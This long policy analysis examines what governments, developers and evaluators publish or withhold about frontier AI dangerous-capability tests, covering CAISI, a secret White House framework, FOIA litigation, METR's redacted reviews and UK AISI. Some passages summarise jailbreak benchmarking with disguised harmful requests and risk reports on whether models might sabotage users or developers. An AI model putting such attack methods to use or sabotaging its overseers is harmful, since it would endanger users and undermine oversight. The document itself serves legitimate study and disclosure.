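Both reports therefore contained information about the offensive abilities of American models, tested with some safeguards switched off. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview a score of 57.2% on the browser benchmark, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. If officials meant to keep all such scores from the public, publishing these two reports undermined that aim. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt, or relaxed it, but they have not publicly explained which.

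The method matters when comparing these scores. The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same browser benchmark, slightly higher than CAISI's figure, and doesn't explain the difference.

Neither report covers propaganda or censorship, which CAISI had measured in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to study whether Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate".

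### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework for testing covered models by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, an unnamed White House official confirmed this to reporters but would not describe the framework's contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The official said that not being classified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

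OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the AI framework. On 4 August White House staff discussed the finished version with companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, but those not invited did not learn what it contained. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said the White House did not plan to release the framework. The executive order did not require the White House to release it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it.

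The framework is expected to contain the detailed confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is allowed to announce that it passed or failed a government test.

### Questions from Congress

Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House in early August how it assessed frontier models and what its policy was on limiting access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). A letter on the subject from Senator Schiff's office (2026), dated 3 August, is addressed to six officials whose offices had a part in the policy: three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff, Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

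Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked for the "specific justifications" for blocking CAISI's reports and removing the notice of its agreements. He also objected that CAISI no longer published its findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test for either in future. He asked for a reply by 1 September.

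Khanna's letter quoted the Kimi K3 assessment, so he knew that CAISI was still publishing some assessments. His complaint about propaganda is narrower than a claim that CAISI had stopped publishing, and the July reports support his complaint.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August. It also asked for the names of participants, the terms of participation and the government's legal authority. It had received no documents by 1 September, when it sued Cairncross's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls.

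Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the government has created a secret system of regulation. In one of its main examples, the Commerce Department bureau used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models within 90 minutes. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. In between, the government let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 but did not publish their names or how it chose them.

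The organisation's suit is about the rules for testing, so winning would not by itself release any model's score. The organisation did not ask for classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argued that its request was urgent because new models appear every few weeks, and each may be subject to rules that nobody outside the process can read.

Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to search for records by 15 September and release all non-exempt records by the end of that month. The two sides instead reached an agreement in September, and the organisation narrowed its request to four types of document. On 30 October Cairncross's office refused to release the key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

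With its letter the office sent a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each withheld record and gives its reason for withholding it. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index covers 60 pages in 30 records, all withheld in full:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited Exemptions 1 (classified information), 3 (another statute) and 5 (internal deliberation).
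- A seven-page draft executive order from May includes discussion of legal authority between Cairncross's office and Justice Department lawyers. The government cited Exemption 5.
- Another 28 records, totalling 46 pages, are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information).

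The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was approving trusted partners more than a month before it completed the framework.

#### How strong the government's reasons are

The use of Exemption 1 for the framework is surprising, since a White House official had described it as unclassified in August. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been wrong. The executive order on classified information allows an agency to classify a document after someone requests it under FOIA, but only document by document, and a senior official must take part in or direct the decision. A court could ask when the government classified the framework and who decided.

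The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. That law protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. It might cover some of the material behind the trusted partner lists, but it less obviously applies to a document setting out the government's own procedures.

Exemption 4 fits the messages better. The government said it had derived the partner lists from confidential customer lists, and a company's customers can be a commercial secret. The exemption would not necessarily justify withholding every line, since agencies must release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

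Exemption 5 probably protects much of the draft order, particularly the legal advice. Whether it protects the finished framework is less certain. Courts generally do not let agencies use the exemption's protection for deliberations to hide a policy they have adopted and put into effect, and officials had already discussed the framework with companies. The government also claimed the separate privilege for presidential communications, which can extend to final decisions. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

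### CAISSI in the autumn

CAISI still had no permanent director when it became CAISSI in the autumn. The White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director has run the unit on an acting basis since then.

In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026) on 8 November, two former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political pressure could lead officials to alter or suppress findings. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring the unit more influence and money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

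The Associated Press also reported that the unit had stopped publishing its research. The unit was still publishing in July, but it may have stopped since. The joint Kimi K3 report, last updated on 12 August, appears to be its most recent public assessment of a named model. A copy of CAISSI's web page from 24 November still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news item. NIST says the unit's duties still include evaluating American and foreign systems.

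In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISSI, so a restriction on CAISSI's own reports evidently did not stop a company from publishing joint work. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the benchmark gave the government "another tool" for assessing AI risk.

The administration has since concentrated on oversight by the companies themselves. In a voluntary pact signed in late September, AI developers promised to set up internal safety teams, work with outside auditors and create an independent board. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reported that, as of early December, they planned for the board to meet by 31 January 2027. The commitments the article describes do not include publishing government test results, and CAISSI does not appear to have been ordered since then to resume publication.

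### Which legal instruments the government used

The government has relied on four instruments, each covering different information. Treating them all as "classification" would overstate the legal basis for the June halt.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who can lift it | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal instruction | CAISI's own public reports | The officials who gave it, or their superiors | Request the reports under FOIA |
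| Classification | The cyber benchmarks and thresholds, and now apparently the framework | The official who classified the information, a superior or the president | Request a declassification review, or sue under FOIA |
| Nondisclosure terms | Models and information shared under the framework | Normally the parties that agreed to them | Request the government's copies under FOIA |
| FOIA exemptions | The 30 records in the lawsuit | The agency, unless another law forbids release | Sue, and ask a judge to review the grounds |

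An internal instruction is legally the simplest way to control publication. Senior officials can normally decide what an agency publishes, and no statute appears to require CAISI to release its evaluations. The AI Action Plan favours publishing some results on Chinese models, but only "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to officials.

Classification has stricter conditions. An authorised official must identify the damage that disclosure could cause. Officials could probably do this for the tasks in a secret cyber benchmark, or for a score that would reveal the benchmark's threshold, but they would struggle to do it for a model's score on a public benchmark that any competent laboratory can run.

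Nondisclosure terms bind the companies and agencies that accept them. They may explain why some of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations are unpublished, but they are unlikely to explain withholding a test of an open-weight Chinese model, since CAISI can download the model without the developer's cooperation.

FOIA exemptions let an agency refuse a request for records but usually don't prohibit it from publishing them. The October letter therefore explains why Protect Democracy did not receive the framework, but it provides no legal basis for the instruction CAISI received in June.

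### The missing unclassified category

No public evidence shows that officials used the controlled unclassified information (CUI) system. Neither the reports of the June instruction nor the accounts of the October letter mention a CUI category, and the official registry had no category for AI evaluations in June. Passages in CAISI's files may still carry CUI markings that the public cannot see.

Without a CUI category to limit it, the halt was broader than the CUI rules would probably have allowed. Those rules require a legal basis for each controlled passage. CAISI could probably have found one for an unpatched software flaw but not for a verdict on a model. An instruction to stop publishing assessments covers all of their contents, including results that no law protects.

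It also left CAISI's staff and partners without the usual means of objecting. They could have challenged a CUI marking, but the instruction did not mark anything as CUI. The CUI rules on ending controls, and their ban on using controls to hide embarrassing information, also do not apply to an ordinary decision not to publish.

Federal whistleblower law might protect an employee who went to the press. It covers certain disclosures of wrongdoing or danger unless a statute, or an executive order on national security or foreign affairs, requires secrecy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation could not remove this protection. An informal instruction should have even less legal force. But the employee would still need to reasonably believe that the information revealed something serious, such as illegality or a specific danger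 to public safety, and wanting good research to be published would not be enough.

The same informality makes the halt easy to reverse. Officials could let CAISI resume publication the same day, without amending a regulation or removing a category from the registry, and could stop it again just as quickly. John Poindexter's information policy was a written document, so when Congress objected to it in 1987, critics could attack its text and the White House could rescind it. Critics of the June instruction have only press reports, so they may find it hard to establish whether it is still in force.

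Congress could require CAISSI to publish certain results, or demand the unpublished reports. If it asks developers for them instead, those with federal contracts may have to notify the White House before responding, under November's contractor order.

Anyone else can file a FOIA request for a particular evaluation. CAISI could refuse only if an exemption applied, such as the one for a developer's trade secrets. A White House instruction not to publish would not be enough on its own. CAISI would have fewer grounds for withholding its tests of Chinese open-weight models, because those tests involve no confidential material from an American developer.

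## What do developers, outside evaluators and other governments publish and withhold?

CAISI now rarely publishes results on named models, but developers still report many of their own. They usually disclose that a test took place, what they concluded and some scores. They outline the method and withhold most of the test materials. Outside evaluators often work under agreements that let the developer remove passages before publication. California and the European Union require some disclosure, but both let companies omit sensitive details.

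### Developers' system cards

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Three tests reported in 2025, in system cards or similar documents, show what developers typically publish and withhold.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, includes a human uplift study, which measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days to write a plan. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic published the averages and described the set-up, but withheld the plans and the full marking scheme. Readers can see that the model helped, but not whether it helped with the steps where novices usually fail.

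For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported results from TroubleshootingBench, a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used, with three questions about each. Twelve experts with doctorates answered the questions for comparison, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as a rough threshold for concern. OpenAI did not publish the procedures, which also keeps models from memorising them.

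Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had reached its alert threshold but not the level it treats as critical. Outsiders who can't see the newer challenges can't tell how reassuring the second result is, because most human experts might also fail them.

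### What companies have promised to share

Most developers with large models have also published a safety framework, which is a policy on how they will test for and respond to severe risks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated 12 of these policies against 65 criteria. Scores for transparency about evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic highest, followed by OpenAI and Microsoft at 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it said only that it aimed to tell the authorities about certain dangerous models and did not commit to publishing results.

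These ratings measure developers' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. Google DeepMind published its Gemini 3 Pro results despite its weaker commitment, and a company with a strong commitment could still break it. Developers have also revised their frameworks since they were rated.

All 12 companies scored 0% on the criterion of committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Some companies allow this in practice, but evaluators have no published promise to rely on if their findings embarrass a developer.

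### What outside evaluators are allowed to see

A developer can limit both what an evaluator sees and what the evaluator may then publish. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary for describing what evaluators see. It divides the information an evaluator might receive into four types: training data, the way the developer has set up the model for use, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. For each type, it describes minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure.

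For the developer's own test results, the difference is large:

- With minimal disclosure, the evaluator receives only assertions, such as a yes-or-no statement about whether internal tests gave conflicting results.
- Substantial disclosure adds the method, the sample size and the confidence intervals.
- At the comprehensive level, the evaluator can read full internal reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave.

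OpenAI once gave METR, an outside evaluator, a minimal statement confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The statement was useful, though METR could not check it. A comprehensive release would have allowed a check, but it would also have included more information that could help an attacker or a competitor if it leaked.

Charnock and colleagues combined these levels with limits on how deeply evaluators can examine the model and for how long. Their access levels range from only sending the model prompts and reading its answers to inspecting and altering its internal workings. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. But outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. After such a short test, evaluators may publish a cautious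 verdict because they ran out of time, even if the developer removed nothing from their report.

Developers have reason to worry about leaks. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents, listed in its *Updates*. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

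### Redactions in METR's earlier reviews

METR, formerly ARC Evals, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It relies on donations and accepts no payment from developers for its work, though they let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's agreements have let developers remove confidential material, with very different effects. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Readers lost little, because none of the redacted material affected METR's conclusions.

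Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence for a study, published in May 2026, of AI agents inside companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve what non-public evidence METR released.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 pilot report (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic did much the same for a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. METR (2026) discussed the redactions in its public review, which gave readers an outside opinion on the text Anthropic had removed.

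Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. Readers may never notice omitted evidence, because no redaction marks where it is missing.

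METR (2026) agreed with the February report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. But it found the published evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", a mistake outsiders could not have caught from the published verdict and summary.

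### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

The clearest recent case of redaction concerns how far AI is speeding up AI research. METR studied the company's rate of progress and did not give a model dangerous tasks, so the work was not a standard dangerous-capability evaluation. The findings still matter for safety because faster progress could leave less time to find and control new dangers.

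METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and internal documents, and it held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small number of items it considered too sensitive, according to the blogger thezvi, who quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

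METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in how METR built the analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks.

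METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It subjectively estimated that the use of AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that finding, and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the work.

Anthropic's system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the public had not seen, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A developer that reports only on released models can therefore publish accurate scores and still leave outsiders with an outdated picture.

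#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative but let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. The redactions covered METR's analysis of possible obstacles to further progress, so readers cannot check one of the findings that matter most for forecasting.

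Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to move faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

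Both reasons are plausible, but they apply to the same facts, so an outsider cannot tell which passages Anthropic would still have removed for safety if it had no competitors.

#### How METR told its readers

METR could not overrule a redaction, but its terms let it disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. It put a notice at the top of the report and, further down, a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

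Such a notice is better than silence, because readers can give less weight to a conclusion when they know its evidence is missing. But some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The notice also cannot replace the evidence. METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and experts who cannot see it cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it differently.

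#### Two versions of the August risk report

METR published a second review the same day, comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reported that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which was more likely too high than too low, although the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

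In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The public statement may have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor well below 2. Publishing the estimate with its range would have prevented that impression while revealing little about how Anthropic trains its models.

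### UK AISI's publication practice

UK AISI decides case by case what to publish. Its stated approach since 2024 has been to release selected results, keep details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot tailor models to its tests, and withhold commercially sensitive or national security information.

It has sometimes published scores without naming the models. Its May 2024 report on five language models identified them only by colour, so policymakers could see what current models could do, but customers could not use the results to choose between them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* concentrated on general trends, such as the rise in models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks from just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50%.

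More recently, UK AISI has published results for named models. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which included the 32-step simulated network attack that it later used on Kimi K3. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

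The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%. The result therefore shows that the model could sometimes finish the attack, but not how reliably. UK AISI described the stages of the attack in general terms and did not publish a transcript that someone could follow to repeat it.

British officials published a verdict and scores for a leading American model's offensive abilities two months before the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing assessments. An allied government had evidently judged this level of detail acceptable, though that does not prove that publication was safe.

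### How MLCommons divided its results

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has explained its publication decisions in unusual detail. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight open-weight models resist known jailbreaks. The researchers sent each of 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, both plainly and in disguised forms. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones.

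Results varied widely around the average. The three smaller models deteriorated by about 21 points, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than before. Those three may be robust, or may have failed to understand the disguised requests.

Maple and colleagues published each model's overall grade, along with results for each type of harm and attack averaged across all eight models. They also published the scoring rules and the measured error rates of the automated graders. They withheld the exact attacks, the disguised prompts, the code and the graders' instructions. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

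The prompts were kept secret because attackers could reuse them and because developers could train models to recognise them without making the models safer in general. Reuse by attackers is a greater concern for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The team withheld each model's scores for individual types of harm for a third reason: it could not yet give reliable margins of error. The automated graders still made too many mistakes, and 24 requests per category is a small sample. The team plans to publish more of these scores once the measurements improve, but expects to keep publishing results on indiscriminate weapons only as averages across models.

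On child sexual exploitation, by contrast, child-safety experts advised the team that publishing results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so the team expects to publish them in future. The team considered who could use each number and for what, rather than automatically keeping the most disturbing subject the most secret.

### Practice at the five levels of detail

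The table compares the published documents. It cannot include tests that nobody has announced, so its first column makes disclosure look more complete than it is.

| Document | Existence | Verdict | Scores | Method | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three developers' 2025 reports | Published | Published | Selected results | In outline | Mostly withheld |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed | Published | Published | Main estimates | Partly redacted | Most of the key evidence redacted |
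| UK AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | Published | Published | Published | In outline | Withheld |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | Published | One grade per model | Overall and averaged results | Detailed, except for the attacks and graders' instructions | Withheld from the public, open to approved reviewers |

All of these publishers released a verdict and at least some scores, and all withheld most of the materials. They differed most in how much they disclosed about their methods. MLCommons could describe its scoring in detail because it was testing public models with its own benchmark, while much of what METR used belonged to Anthropic.

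### Legal duties to publish

Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. Three laws matter most for evaluation results.

#### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

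The law does not require developers to publish test items or transcripts, and a company could probably comply without publishing every score. It allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

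Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state's public records law does not apply to those summaries, so officials may learn of a danger from an unreleased model that the public does not know about.

A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned that it was unclear what would count as such a failure. Many frameworks use phrases like "as appropriate", which make a breach hard to prove.

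#### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Legislators then amended it to follow California's law more closely, including its approach to publication and redaction. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 it did not yet require anyone to publish. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

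Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would need to persuade a judge.

#### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

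A company that signs the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each covered model, normally before release. The report includes evaluation results and samples of the model's output during testing. The AI Office therefore receives some material that developers seldom publish, and the Act requires the office to protect trade secrets.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish a summary of the report only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. California's publication rule is stronger because it applies to every new frontier model from a large developer, though the EU's rule gives the regulator more to check.

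#### The September 2026 pact

AI companies reached a voluntary pact with the White House in late September 2026. Based on iDNES.cz's description, the pact does not appear to add a requirement to publish evaluation results. The outside auditors it promises could see more than the public does, but the companies would still decide how much of the auditors' findings to release unless a law required publication.

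## Is withholding an evaluation result justified?

A published test result can help an attacker choose a tool, but it can also warn a hospital that the tool exists. Withholding the result makes sense only if publishing it would help attackers more than defenders, and if secrecy would not do more damage in other ways, such as by leaving mistakes uncorrected. The case for withholding is strong for working attack details and reusable test questions, but weak for most verdicts. Several of the arguments for withholding justify only a delay.

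### Whether knowledge helps attackers or defenders more

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) used the dispute that followed to develop a way to judge whether publishing research prevents more misuse than it causes.

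They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out or learning it from one another, and then whether attackers could use it. A paper may contain everything an attack requires, or it may be useless without money and expertise. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people would work on a solution once they knew of the danger, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it.

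Whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers depends on the field. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, at least after the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch. Attackers may well find the flaw by themselves, and a programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes it completely and that many computers install automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been worse still, because it would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone build better shelters.

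Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to copy the rules for disclosing software flaws, which both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. One of two students who built their own version of GPT-2 objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month. But misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and people cannot easily stop trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would.

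Unlike the research they had in mind, an evaluation result describes what a model can do but does not give anyone that ability. Their warning therefore applies to some results more than others. The flaws that a model finds in a network-intrusion test are ordinary software flaws, so the software rules suit them fairly well. The rules do not suit a biology test, because nobody can protect the population against a new pathogen in a few weeks. They also do not suit the finding that an open-weight model is good at breaking into networks, because no update can remove that ability from copies people have already downloaded.

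The framework is also limited to security. Shevlane and Dafoe left out benefits such as scientific progress and civilian control of technology, which they noted could justify publication even when it makes misuse somewhat easier.

### The value of a head start

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) used game theory to study when a developer should release a model with strong hacking skills. They modelled the release of models, not test results, but part of their reasoning about timing applies to both.

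In their game, a developer decides how long defenders alone have access to a new model. The defenders and an attacker then race over the same software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and build a working attack, called an exploit. The defenders have to find the flaw, build, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it.

Each step has some probability of success each week, so the average wait for a step is one divided by that probability. For Claude Mythos Preview, the paper's estimates are 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for building a patch and 37% for testing it. Shipping takes one week. If both sides have the model, the average times for a single flaw are:

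- attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks
- defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

The attacker usually finishes before the patch ships. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates fall to 22% for finding a flaw and 14% for building an exploit, and the attacker's average time rises to about 11.7 weeks. The patch then usually ships first, although users take about nine more weeks to install it everywhere.

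In the full game, with two flaws, the best policy for this release was to give defenders about 24 weeks of exclusive access, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. Keeping the model from both sides gave defenders no head start. The direction of these results is more credible than the durations, because Landolt and colleagues got their probabilities from one language model playing five security experts and had no public data on what a delay costs a developer.

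An agency that hides a test result from everyone is doing something similar to withholding the model from both attackers and defenders in the game. Telling defenders first and the public later is closer to the game's best policy. The comparison works well for a software flaw, because early notice lets the maker start on a patch, but less well for a score, which doesn't help anyone make repairs faster.

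The paper also casts doubt on long delays in publishing flaws. The usual deadline for publishing a software flaw is 90 days, sometimes with 30 more. This delay protects users only if attackers do not already know of the flaw, if the maker can patch it before others rediscover it, and if attackers need time to turn the patch into an exploit. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. Attackers used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit and now need hours. If an agency withholds a flaw for months, attackers may learn of it anyway, while the people who could fix it do not.

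### Usable attack details

The most direct argument for secrecy is that a dangerous-capability test can produce dangerous information. In the invented report, the model found two unpatched flaws, and the transcript of a successful intrusion contains instructions that have already worked once. Elicitation techniques could also help an attacker. Even a table of scores is of some use to criminals, because it shows them which free model is best at hacking.

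In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that evaluators should not share information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But Londoño argues that "specific, targeted restrictions" can deal with this without hiding the whole process. UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview gave scores but no transcript, which supports the point.

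Withholding the table of scores would do little to hinder criminals, who can download several models and try each one on a real target. A business choosing between models is much less likely to test for itself how easily attackers can hijack each one, so it loses more from secrecy than a criminal does.

### What the government can detect

Classifying a benchmark can hide the limits of the government's knowledge from adversaries. If a foreign intelligence service knew which intrusion techniques the tests covered, it could concentrate on the others. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, strongly criticizes the June order but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

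Shevlane and Dafoe give an example of how knowledge of a defence can improve an attack. Researchers built a model called Grover to write fake news for study. When they used a detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect than its unfiltered output. The same could happen with a published test for dangerous cyber skills.

This is a good reason to keep the tasks and techniques secret, but not the purpose of the tests or the kinds of model that qualify for them. Londoño sees no justification for hiding "relatively safe information" such as the definition of a covered model. An exact numerical threshold is a harder case, because a developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it. But according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), officials may share the threshold with developers "as appropriate",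 so the companies with the most reason to game the threshold could learn it while the public does not.

In a column for Semafor, Reed Albergotti made a different case for secrecy. He argued that the real use of the White House framework is to let the government learn before others what new models can do. He said this knowledge could be valuable for both cyberattack and defence, and that the government would want to keep it private anyway. This argument is reasonable while a model is unreleased, but much weaker once the model goes on sale and foreign governments can test it too, unless American officials have found a way to get more out of the model than others can.

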